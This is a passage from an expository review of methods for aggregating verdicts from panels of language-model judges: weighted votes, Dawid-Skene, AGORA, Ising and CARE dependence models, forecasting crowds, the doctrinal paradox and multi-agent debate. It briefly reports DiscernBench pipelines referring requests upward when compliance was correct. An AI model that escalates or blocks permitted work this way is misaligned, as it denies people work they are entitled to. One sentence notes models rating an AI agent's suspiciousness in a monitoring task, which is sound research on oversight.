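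2. Put those error rates into the weighted-vote formula to calculate a new probability for each possible answer to each item. These probabilities replace the provisional answers, so an uncertain item counts partly towards each answer in the next round.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Judges that often choose well-supported answers gain weight, and the new weights change which answers are well supported.

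This works if the judges agree mostly because they are right, but it can make matters worse if they agree because they share errors. Suppose the judge with 80% accuracy and the two copies assess many items. The copies always agree, and the explanation that best fits their votes is that they are never wrong. The method will therefore follow them on every item and be right 70% of the time. If the better judge errs independently of the copies, it agrees with them on 62% of items, so the method will estimate that judge's accuracy at 62%. Real judges are rarely exact copies, but a cluster of similar judges can gain too much weight in the same way.

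Dawid-Skene also needs a lot of data when judges give scores. On a five-point scale, it has to estimate 20 separate probabilities for each judge. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, reduces this to five by using the fact that the scores have an order. If item $j$ has an unknown quality $\theta_j$, the probability that judge $i$ gives it a score of at least $k$ is

$$P(Y_{ij}\ge k)=\sigma(\alpha_i\theta_j-\beta_{ik}).$$

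Here $\alpha_i$ is the judge's reliability, or how sharply its scores rise with quality, and the thresholds $\beta_{ik}$ describe how strict it is. As in Dawid-Skene, the procedure alternates between estimating the items' quality and the judges' parameters. A judge that scores at random gets a reliability near zero and has almost no effect. AGORA can also use scores on related criteria to improve each estimate.

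Ahn drew 100 random panels of five from a set of ten models and compared their combined scores with human ratings of summaries (SummEval), chatbot replies (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22). The table gives the average rank correlation with the human ratings for samples of 50 items and for each full dataset.

| Rule | Summaries, 50 | Summaries, all | Replies, 50 | Replies, all | Translations, 50 | Translations, all |
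|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Median | 0.524 | 0.548 | 0.683 | 0.669 | 0.430 | 0.427 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| Mean without the judge that agrees least | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

AGORA beat the mean in at least 95% of the panels on every dataset, but by small amounts. Dawid-Skene did worse than the mean with 50 items and better with the full datasets, as expected of a method that needs a lot of data. Dropping the judge that agreed least with the others achieved about three quarters of AGORA's gain on summaries, but less than a third on chatbot replies.

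Ahn proves that, when judges differ only slightly in reliability, the possible gain over the mean grows with the square of that difference. The proof assumes that judges err independently once an item's quality is fixed. AGORA usually beat the mean even in panels containing two models from one family, but it cannot detect a bias that every judge shares.

The same idea works when judges choose between two items instead of scoring them. *Who can we trust?* (2026) presents a method that jointly estimates a ranking of the items and each judge's reliability, using only the judges' choices.

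### Modelling the dependence between judges

A rule can also estimate which judges tend to vote together and discount their agreement. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms influence one another's direction. If $J_j$ is 1 when judge $j$ accepts an item and 0 when it rejects it, the probability of a set of votes on an item with true label $y$ is

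$$P(J\mid y)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_j h^{(y)}_jJ_j+\sum_{j<k}W^{(y)}_{jk}J_jJ_k\Big).$$

The number $h_j$ describes how readily judge $j$ accepts. The coupling $W_{jk}$ is positive if judges $j$ and $k$ tend to accept together and negative if they tend not to.

If the couplings between judges are the same for sound and unsound items, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but the estimates of its weights and threshold must account for the couplings. If the couplings differ, the best rule also gives weight to particular pairs of votes, because agreement between two judges is then itself evidence about whether the item is sound.

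Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges in which a rule that assumes independence gives one answer a probability of 97%, while the correct calculation gives it 4%. The example is rather artificial. That set of votes occurs on about one item in 400, and two of the three judges are usually wrong. Over all possible votes, assuming independence lowers accuracy from about 86% to 84%.

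Assuming that judges are independent can provably reduce accuracy however many judges there are. Suppose the judges reject unsound reports by a modest majority, but nearly all agree on sound reports, usually to accept and sometimes to reject. Each judge is right more often than wrong on both kinds of report. A rule that assumes independence will reject every sound report that nearly all the judges reject. A rule based on the true pattern of agreement will treat near-unanimity itself as a sign of a sound report, and its error rate will fall towards zero as the panel grows. The proof assumes that the true couplings between judges are known, but in practice they have to be estimated.

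Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three yes-or-no tasks. They estimated the couplings from 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items, using the same kind of alternating procedure as Dawid-Skene.

| Rule | Does a passage answer the question? | Is a comment toxic? | Is a summary correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
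| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising model, same couplings for both labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, different couplings | 90% | 79% | 68% |

These gains are large and required no human labels. But the comparison leaves out the best single judge, so it doesn't show whether using the panel was better than using one model. The fuller model also has 43 numbers to estimate for six judges, and the number of couplings grows with the square of the panel's size.

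*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that a few hidden factors influence many judges at once. One is the item's quality, and the others are distractions, such as its length or style. The method starts with the inverse covariance matrix of the judges' scores, $\Theta$, which describes how each pair of judges is related after accounting for all the others. It splits this matrix as $\Theta = S - L$. The sparse part, $S$, contains direct links between a few pairs of judges, while the low-rank part, $L$, contains the effects of the hidden factors. CARE takes the strongest hidden factor to be quality and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that factor. A second version, for yes-or-no labels and preferences, finds three groups of judges that are independent of each other once the hidden factors are fixed, and uses how the three groups' scores vary together.

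Zhao and colleagues prove that, given enough items, the first version can recover the hidden factors if they differ in strength and affect the judges in sufficiently different ways. But the mathematics can't identify which factor is quality. If the judges' scores depend more on length than on anything else, CARE will use length as its measure of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to check which factor is quality when in doubt.

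The tests of CARE used 11 to 20 small judges on 12 datasets. On the six with numerical scores, the first version had the lowest error every time, on average 17% below that of the plain mean. The largest reported reduction, 26.8%, is relative to a majority vote on one dataset. The plain mean was already much better than a majority vote there, and CARE's error was only 9% below the mean's. *From Many Voices to One*, an earlier version of the paper from 2025, reported a maximum reduction of about 25%. On the six datasets with labels or preferences, the second version always beat a majority vote, while the first did worse than a majority vote on three.

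CARE also reduced some absurd errors. When the answer to be graded was only a semicolon, a majority of the judges accepted it 44% of the time, and CARE never did. But CARE still accepted several other meaningless answers between 37% and 50% of the time.

CARE probably needs a fairly large panel to separate quality from distractions. In Ahn's tests with five judges, it was no better than the mean with 50 items, and only 0.003 to 0.016 better with the full datasets.

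### Combiners trained on known answers

A combiner can also learn from items with known answers. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, train one that gives the judges different weights on different items. It uses the probability that each judge assigns to every possible score, since two judges may both answer 4 when one is certain and the other finds 3 and 5 almost as likely. If judge $j$ gives score $k$ the probability $p_k^{(j)}$, the combined probability of that score is

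$$q_k\propto\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_j w_j\ln p_k^{(j)}\Big),$$

where $w_j$ is the judge's weight on this item and $T$ controls how sharply the result favours the leading scores. A small neural network sets the weights after training on human ratings. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by $q_k$.

Liu and colleagues combined six small judges in ten test conditions, each pairing a dataset with a scoring scale. Their method's rank correlation with human ratings averaged 0.383, compared with 0.304 for the same method with equal weights. The best single judge in each condition averaged 0.341, as did fixed weights that allowed for correlated errors, but the gains over these two were inconclusive. After six more conditions, the advantage over the best single judge was 0.039 and statistically significant, but the advantage over the fixed weights was 0.025 and still inconclusive.

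The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.78 in the first ten conditions, so the six judges provided about 1.2 effective votes. With so little independent information, the modest gains are unsurprising. Adding a better judge could even do harm. COMET, a specialised model for rating translations, reached a correlation of 0.433 alone, but a trained panel that included it reached only 0.162. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using labelled items to decide whether to train weights, use fixed ones, remove weak judges or rely on a single model.

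### Fifteen models and a prediction market

Forecasting makes it possible to compare combination rules on questions that have since received definite answers. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. The models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and had no access to the internet. Douven measured accuracy by the Brier score,

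$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The main test used 94 questions that were settled after every model's training data ended. Douven trained two combiners on 160 older questions. One was a logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight, and the other was a small neural network.

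| Rule | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The log-odds mean did worse than the median. Both trained combiners beat every individual model, but only the logistic regression beat a constant forecast of 50%, and only slightly.

Douven attributes the improvement to differences between the models' errors. The logistic regression gave larger weights to models whose errors differed more from the others', not to more accurate models. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. A formula based only on the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's probabilities scored 0.243, but Douven found it using data that included about half of the 94 questions.

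Much of the gain may have a simpler explanation. The models were overconfident, and a trained combiner can lower its Brier score just by moving forecasts closer to 50%. The two-model formula can never give a probability below 27% or above 73%. The logistic regression also beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from avoiding large errors on some of them. But this can't explain the whole gain, because the trained combiners were also better at ranking events that happened above events that didn't, a task on which the mean did no better than chance.

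Answers that leaked through training data strongly affected the comparison between models. Every model that Douven could check was more accurate on questions settled before its training data ended, by 5 to 26 percentage points. On the original set of 208 questions, most of them older, the average forecast of the five small models had a Brier score 36% worse than that of the ten larger ones. On the 94 later questions, the gap was only 9%, and Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth. The trained combiners learned their weights from the older questions, whose answers some models may have memorized, so those weights may not suit new questions.

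The prediction market was much more accurate than the models. On the 208 questions, its final prices scored 0.098, compared with 0.266 for the mean of the models. Final prices reflect later news, so Douven also used the market's price from the date each model's training data ended. The individual models' scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's.

Even this comparison isn't quite equal, because about three quarters of the questions had already been settled by that date for the newest models, so the "matched" price was usually the final one. The three GPT models offer a fairer comparison. Only 27 of the questions had been settled when their data ended, and their scores were about 1.6 to 1.7 times the market's. Douven didn't compare the trained combiners with the market on the same questions, so we don't know how much of the gap they would close.

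### Why some rules gain so little

These gains seem to conflict with Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Dawid-Skene and accuracy weights recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Part of the difference is that Kohli measures the share of that loss recovered, while the Ising model's improvement from 80% to 90% is relative to a majority vote. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't estimate how well independent judges would have done, so their method may still leave much of the loss unrecovered.

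The gain from weighting also depends on how much the judges differ in accuracy. Kohli's judges were about equally accurate on MNLI, so weighting could add little. Ahn's result implies that it can help more when some judges are very weak. But on SNLI, accuracy weights didn't help even though Kohli's best judge was well ahead of the panel. A judge that is right 84% of the time gets only about twice the weight of one that is right 70% of the time, so several weaker judges that make the same error can still outvote it.

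Dawid-Skene and accuracy weights also assume independent errors, so unlike CARE and the Ising model, they can't use patterns in how judges' errors correlate. But modelling correlation doesn't guarantee a gain, and Kohli's results with a correlation-based rule were mixed.

The most important condition is probably whether shared errors can be detected from the verdicts. If judges A and B favour long reports but C does not, a rule that uses verdicts on many reports can detect the pattern and discount it. If all three judges accept the same invented figure, no rule that uses only their votes can distinguish the result from a correct unanimous verdict. Running CARE and the Ising model on Kohli's nine judges would show how many of their shared errors can be detected from the verdicts.

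## What if a verdict depends on several connected judgements?

Majority votes, medians and weighted votes all combine one judgement per item from each judge. But a verdict often depends on several judgements, and then the panel's combined judgements can contradict each other even if every judge is consistent.

Suppose a pipe report is acceptable if and only if it is accurate and complete. Judge A thinks it is both. Judge B thinks it is accurate but that it leaves out the cost of repairing the roads. Judge C thinks it is complete but that it gets the central cost figure wrong.

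| | Accurate? | Complete? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel can find the report accurate and complete yet reject it, because different judges make up the two majorities. A and B find the report accurate, A and C find it complete, and only A finds it both.

A group can accept every condition for a conclusion by majority vote and still reject the conclusion. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because they first studied it in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay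 is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though two of the three accept each condition.

### The same problem with scores

Suppose three judges score a report from 1 to 5 on each of two criteria, and the report needs a total of 7 to pass. They give (5, 1), (1, 5) and (4, 4). The median on each criterion is 4, so the report passes with a total of 8 if we add the medians. But the judges' own totals are 6, 6 and 8, so the report fails with a score of 6 if we take the median of the totals instead.

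The mean avoids this contradiction because the average scores add up to the average total (6.67). But it doesn't help with every scoring rule. If a report needs at least 3 on each criterion, it passes with mean scores of 3.33, even though two of the three judges would fail it because they each gave it a 1 on a criterion.

Dietrich and List give an example in which both the median and the mean give inconsistent results. Three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which must equal the product of the first two. Each expert's estimates are consistent. The median estimates of the first two are €106,000 and 26 million workers, whose product is €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. The product of the mean estimates of the first two is €3,090 billion, but the mean estimate of total output is about €3,016 billion.

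### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule can't solve the problem without some sacrifice. If a panel must judge two claims and also whether both are true, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible set of opinions, as long as each judge is consistent.
2. It gives every judge the same influence.
3. It treats every statement alike, so the panel's answer depends only on which judges accept that statement, and in the same way for all statements.
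4. The panel takes a side on every question, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from its other answers.

The table above contains most of the proof. Under the second and third conditions, whether the panel accepts a statement can depend only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept that the report is accurate, two that it is complete, and two that it is not both accurate and complete, so the panel must accept all three statements or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept that the report is both accurate and complete, because it has to accept either that statement or its negation. But then it must also accept that the report is accurate, which it has not done.

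We can extend the argument to any larger odd panel by adding pairs of judges, one who thinks the report is both accurate and complete and one who thinks it is neither. Each pair adds one supporter and one opponent to each of the three statements, so the majorities don't change. With an even number of judges, a tie on whether the report is both accurate and complete is enough, because the panel would have to accept both answers or neither.

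The third condition is the easiest to question, because there is little reason to settle accuracy, completeness and acceptance in the same way when acceptance depends on the other two. Dietrich and List prove a similar result that holds even if a panel uses a different rule for each question, and that also covers numerical scores. It applies whenever a set of three or more judgements is inconsistent but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed, as with "accurate", "complete" and "rejected".

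Their theorem still requires a rule to be consistent, treat judges equally, and answer each question using only the judgements about that question. The rule must also be neutral when the panel divides between two complete assessments, and its result must not change when another judge comes to agree with it. The mean fails the last requirement, so it can be consistent for simple totals without contradicting the theorem. For example, if half the judges say 10 and half say 20, the mean is 15, but it rises if one of the judges who said 10 changes to 15.

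### Ways out and their costs

A panel can vote on the criteria and derive the verdict from the results. In the example, the panel then accepts the report. The outcome is always consistent and comes with reasons, but it can go against the verdict of a majority, or even of the whole panel, as in the case of the employees. The panel must also agree on which judgements are basic. That is easy when a rubric defines the verdict, but harder when many quantities depend on one another, as in economics or climate science.

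If the panel votes only on the verdict, it follows the majority and rejects the report. But it has no collective reason for the rejection, because there is no fault that most of the judges agree on. This is a problem if a model has to revise the draft.

The panel can also settle the questions in order of priority and let earlier answers limit later ones. The order can then determine the outcome. If the panel votes on the verdict first and accuracy second, it rejects the report, finds it accurate and must conclude that it is incomplete. If it votes on completeness second instead, it finds the report complete and must conclude that it is inaccurate. In both cases, the drafting model would be asked to fix a fault that only one judge found.

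The panel can also choose the consistent set of answers closest to the judges' own. One way to measure distance is to count how many of the judges' answers a set contradicts. In the example, A's, B's and C's sets each contradict four answers, while calling the report inaccurate and incomplete contradicts five. The result is a three-way tie between accepting the report, rejecting it as inaccurate and rejecting it as incomplete. Counting disagreements about the verdict twice would favour rejection but leave a tie over the reason. A larger panel would often avoid ties, but the result would still depend on how the panel measures distance.

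A panel can also require more than a simple majority. With $k$ yes-or-no questions, its answers can't contradict one another if more than $(k-1)/k$ of the judges support each one. Fewer than one judge in $k$ then dissents from each answer, so at least one judge, whose own answers are consistent, must agree with all of them. However, the panel is less likely to reach a conclusion under this rule. With three questions and three judges, the rule requires unanimity, and the panel in the example would reach no conclusion at all.

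Enforcing consistency can also make a panel easier to manipulate. Dietrich and List prove that no rule for connected questions can prevent manipulation while always giving consistent answers, treating judges equally and remaining neutral between rival assessments. If the panel votes on the criteria, for example, B can secure a rejection by calling the report inaccurate as well as incomplete. A judge that forms an overall impression first and then fills in the rubric to match would have the same effect, even unintentionally.

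### Which vote is more accurate?

*The doctrinal paradox* (2018) compares voting on the criteria with voting on the verdict, using a model in which each judge has some probability of being right about each criterion. Suppose this probability is 80% and all errors are independent. A majority of three is then right about each criterion 89.6% of the time, so a vote on two criteria accepts a report that meets both with probability $0.896^2$, or 80%. A single judge has only a 64% chance of being right about both criteria, so a vote on the verdict accepts the same report with probability 70%. The vote on the verdict is slightly better at stopping bad reports, accepting 6.9% of those that fail one criterion, compared with 9.3% for the vote on the criteria.

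The difference grows with the number of criteria. With four criteria, a single judge accepts a sound report 41% of the time ($0.8^4$). A panel of three accepts 64% of sound reports if it votes on each criterion, but 37% if it votes on the verdict. Adding judges would lower the 37% further, because each judge is more likely to reject a sound report than accept it.

This calculation assumes that judges invent faults as often as they miss them. If they often miss faults but rarely invent them, like the lenient judges in AICET's study, then B and C are probably both right about the pipe report. In that case, the vote on the criteria discards two correct objections, and the panel should reject the report.

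### How often do panels contradict themselves?

No study appears to have measured how often this contradiction arises among language-model judges. The calculation above gives rates of about 10% for sound reports with two criteria and 28% for those with four, but it assumes that judges make independent errors, which real judges don't.

Liu and Xia (2021) prove in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* that adding judges does not always make a panel less likely to contradict itself. Suppose a report should be accepted only if it is both accurate and complete. If 70% of potential judges consider it both, and the rest divide equally between only accurate, only complete and neither, the probability of a contradiction falls exponentially as the panel grows. But if 32% consider it both, 32% only accurate, 32% only complete and 4% neither, then 64% find it accurate and 64% find it complete,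 while only 32% would accept it. A larger panel is then more likely to contradict itself.

Liu and Xia note that a lack of data has held back research on human groups, partly because courts and similar bodies decide few cases and keep much of their work private. Language-model panels should be easier to study, since a program can save every judge's answer on every criterion. Those answers often differ. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed on 21.5% of 2,793 paired judgements about whether research answers met particular criteria.

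The panel's median answers can contradict each other only if different judges object to different criteria. Dietrich and List show that the median is always consistent if, for any two judges, one scores at least as high as the other on every question. With an odd number of judges, the same judge is then in the middle on every question, and the panel adopts that judge's answers. Contradictions should therefore be rare if judges differ mainly in strictness, and more common if they notice different faults.

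### Rubrics and pipelines

Benchmarks use both approaches. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges vote on each assertion in the rubric. In *GPBam* (2026), a test of German public law, three judges each give an essay a single score, and the median is the final score.

Voting on each criterion and taking the median of the judges' total scores can produce very different results from the same judgements. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and each of three judges marks an answer as failing three of them, with no overlap between judges. Every criterion then has at least two votes in its favour, so voting on each criterion gives a score of 100%. But each judge's total score is 70%, so the median is also 70%.

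Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DLawBench*, measured the effect of another choice, whether to use the median or the mean of three judges' scores. In their benchmark, a model interviews a simulated client and writes a legal memo, which GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro assess. The table shows how much the scores, which run from 0 to 1, would change if the mean replaced the median.

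| What the score measures | Scores compared | Average change | Share changing by more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts covered | 26,519 | 0.037 | 27.3% |
| Necessary questions asked | 31,640 | 0.061 | 50.3% |
| Facts correctly treated | 26,519 | 0.035 | 25.9% |
| Legal issues addressed | 31,640 | 0.066 | 51.3% |
| Claims supported | 26,095 | 0.037 | 28.7% |

The choice of rule thus changes individual scores considerably, especially on the two measures that require the most professional judgement. But the comparison doesn't show which rule is more accurate, and changes in opposite directions may cancel out when a model's scores are averaged over many cases.

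Even so, the rule could affect close rankings, because the benchmark doesn't use the same rule for every model. It takes the median when all three judges score a model. A judge doesn't score models from its own developer, so those models get the mean of the other two scores. On legal reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7, scored by two judges, leads Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, scored by three, by 0.440 to 0.435. A gap that small could depend on the rule or on which judges took part.

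Zhang and colleagues defend the median as the equivalent of a majority vote when judges give scores. The two are equivalent for a single yes-or-no item, but most of their scores are the share of many items that a memo satisfies. As the ten-criterion example shows, the median of those shares can differ from the share of items that a majority approves. Since the judges assess each item separately, the same data could show how often this happens.

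A pipeline involves a similar choice. Suppose the first stage checks accuracy and the second checks completeness. If the panel votes after each stage, the pipe report passes both. If each judge works through both stages alone and the panel votes only at the end, the report fails by two to one. With three stages and votes like the employees', voting after each stage would pass a report that every judge would reject, and this can happen even if no errors build up from one stage to the next.

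If each criterion goes to a different judge, majorities can't conflict, because there is only one opinion on each criterion. But combining those opinions can still go wrong. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested models on whether to comply with a request at work, refuse it or refer it to a higher authority. Eight models, most of them small and all now outdated, each handled 2,400 cases in three ways.

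| Arrangement | Correct decisions | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides directly | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| One specialist assesses all three criteria, then a final model decides | 59.9% | 15.8% |
| Three specialists assess one criterion each, then a final model decides | 55.5% | 28.3% |

The unnecessary referral rate is the share of cases calling for compliance or refusal that the system instead referred upwards. About half the increase in this rate appeared even when one specialist assessed all the criteria, so dividing the work can't explain all of it. The way the final model combined the recommendations seems to have contributed, since a majority vote of the three specialists produced fewer unnecessary referrals for most models. The choice of specialists also mattered, because all three checked for reasons not to comply. With Phi-4, removing the specialist that checked whether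 a request needed higher approval reduced the rate from 41.9% to 22.7%.

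## Does discussion make a group of models more accurate?

The rules described so far combine judgements as given, whereas discussion lets the judges revise them first. Most experiments test discussion on questions with known answers, and only a few test it on judging. When copies of one model answer questions, discussion is usually no more accurate than a vote. It sometimes helps when different models give scores or forecasts.

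### Voting before and after discussion

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested groups of five copies of one small model. The copies' answers vary because the model chooses its words partly at random. The study used the usual procedure. Each copy first answers alone, then revises its answer in each round after reading the others' answers and its own. A majority vote on the last answers gives the result.

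Choi and colleagues compared this vote with a vote on the first answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B after two rounds in which every copy read all the others' answers.

| Test | One model | Vote without discussion | Vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% |
| School mathematics | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% |
| Medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
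| Choosing how a text continues | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Common sense | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Choosing the more helpful or harmless reply | 47.7% | 48.7% | 49.7% |
| Average | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |

With Llama 3.1 8B, one model averaged 62.0%, the vote 72.4% and the best of nine discussion settings 69.9%. The settings varied the number of rounds and whose answers each model could read. Discussion scored lower than the vote even though it used three times as many answers.

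Qwen's loss came entirely from the two mathematics tests. On the other five tests, discussion beat voting by an average of 1.3 points. Voting works especially well in arithmetic because models that make mistakes rarely arrive at the same wrong number, so even two correct answers can win. With Llama, discussion did worse than voting on most of the tests. The last test in the table is the closest to judging, but we can learn little from it because Qwen did no better than chance.

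Both models are small and now old. In further tests with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and with GPT-4, discussion and voting usually scored within about a point of each other.

Choi and colleagues also found that whether discussion or voting scores higher can depend on how a program extracts the models' answers. On school mathematics, discussion scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% when they used the extraction method from the 2023 experiments by Du and colleagues. When they told the models to state their final answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and discussion 88.7%. Some of the early evidence for discussion may therefore reflect misread answers.

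### Why expected belief can stay constant

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model of discussion. Each participant has a weight for every possible answer, and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. When a participant reads a peer's answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight.

Suppose a participant has a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It then reads the answer of one peer, who is right with probability 0.6. If the peer is right, the participant's belief rises to 4/6, and if the peer is wrong, it falls to 3/6. Its expected belief is

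$$0.6\times\frac{4}{6}+0.4\times\frac{3}{6}=0.6.$$

Reading the answer changes the participant's belief, but the average change is zero. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale.

The same holds for larger groups. If a participant has total weight $S$ and belief $p$, and reads $n$ answers that are each right with probability $p$, it expects $np$ of them to be right. Its expected new belief is

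$$\frac{Sp+np}{S+n}=p.$$

This is true in every round, so a longer discussion doesn't help either.

The proof concerns one participant's belief, so the accuracy of the group's vote can still change. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) notes that discussion may affect how strongly the participants' answers correlate. Suppose five participants each start with weights of 3 and 2. A majority vote on their first answers is right 68.3% of the time. If each then reads all five answers, including its own, and answers again, each is still right 60% of the time. But their new answers all depend on the same five earlier ones, so the majority's accuracy falls to 66.7%.

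The model makes the strong assumptions that every answer a participant reads adds the same weight, whether its author was certain or guessing, and that reasons have no effect. Suppose judge C explains that the pipe report's central cost figure doesn't appear in the cited source. A and B add 1 to the weight for rejection, just as they would if C had given no reason. A real judge could check the source and reverse its verdict. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a step in which each participant assesses what it has read, and proves that expected belief can then rise if these assessments favour the right answer.

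The proof also assumes that the participants are identical and all read one another. But using different models isn't enough to make discussion helpful. Suppose the participant with weights 3 and 2 exchanges answers with a better one with weights 4 and 1. The weaker participant's expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.633 and the stronger one's falls from 0.8 to 0.767, so their average stays at 0.7. Choi and colleagues prove this generally for participants that have equal total weights and all read one another. For the average to rise, participants that are right must be harder to sway or more persuasive than those that are wrong.

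To test the theory, Choi and colleagues measured the copies' average accuracy from the first round of discussion to the fifth, and found that it changed little on most tests. But this comparison leaves out the first exchange, when accuracy sometimes changed a lot even though the theory predicts no change. A single Qwen model was right on 81.4% of the arithmetic questions, but the five copies averaged only 54.0% after reading one another's answers once. Llama's average on common-sense questions rose from 67.7% to 71.7%.

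The fall in arithmetic accuracy is strange because most of the answers each copy read were right. One possible cause is the limit of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) on each reply. A copy that went through the other solutions first may have run out of space before giving its own answer.

### Groups of different models

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found more benefit from discussion. They adapted a procedure for human groups to three small models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

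Each model first answered alone and wrote a short justification. The three then entered a simulated chat room, where each could see its own first answer but not the others'. They took turns in random order, writing messages of about seven words, until they agreed on a value or reached ten rounds. Nearly every group agreed. In three of the four studies, each model then gave another answer in private.

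In the first study, discussion made the groups' estimates more accurate, but they were still poor. The models looked at 14 photographs of a jar and estimated how many plastic disks it held. The true numbers ranged from 38 to 589. The mean of a group's three initial estimates had an average squared error of 0.195 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.164 for the group's agreed estimate. The typical error therefore fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. Models that saw one another's numbers without talking also improved, but by less.

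The second study is the most relevant to panels of judges. The models rated 100 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which had chosen half for oral presentation and rejected the rest. Across 600 discussions, the agreed ratings matched the conference's decisions better than the mean of the first ratings did. The improvement was modest, averaging a quarter of its standard deviation. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, which also improves when ratings that already lean the right way become more extreme. The groups may therefore have become more confident without making many more correct decisions.

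Discussion also improved the models' ratings in a monitoring task, where they assessed how suspicious an AI agent's behaviour was.

In the last study, the models forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. The average of four groups' agreed forecasts was more accurate than the average of their 12 initial forecasts on 31 of the 44. The favourites on Polymarket, a betting market, won 35 times, so more confidence in the favourites would probably also have improved the forecasts. The agreed forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from Polymarket's prices even though the models had no recent news, but 44 results are too few to rule out a modest difference.

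Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues repeated the first two studies with groups of three copies of one model. None of the three models gained significantly from discussion with copies of itself. For the jar estimates, a Bayesian analysis moderately favoured no effect. The evidence from the paper reviews is weaker, because that test used only 20 papers and could have missed a small gain.

Mixed groups still did worse than the best single model in three of the four studies. Averaging Gemini's separate answers beat the mixed groups on jars and football, and averaging Claude's beat them on papers.

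### Forecasts by larger models

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested more capable models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model first gave a probability with reasons, then read all three forecasts in its group and updated its own. The group's forecast was the median.

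Schneider and Schramm measured accuracy by log loss, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better. They tested groups of different models and groups of copies of the same model, and gave the members either the same background information or different pieces of it.

| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
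| Different models | Different pieces | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Copies of one model | Different pieces | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Only groups of different models with the same information improved significantly, by 0.020. This is like raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. The result is only suggestive, because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for it, and the result doesn't meet the simplest correction's threshold of p < 0.0125.

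The background information did not improve the models' first forecasts, so the experiment couldn't show whether discussion helps a group pool facts that only some members have.

### When confidence is informative

Discussion raises the models' expected belief in the correct answer if confident answers are right more often and the models give them more weight. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, where each model states its confidence from 0 to 10 alongside its answer.

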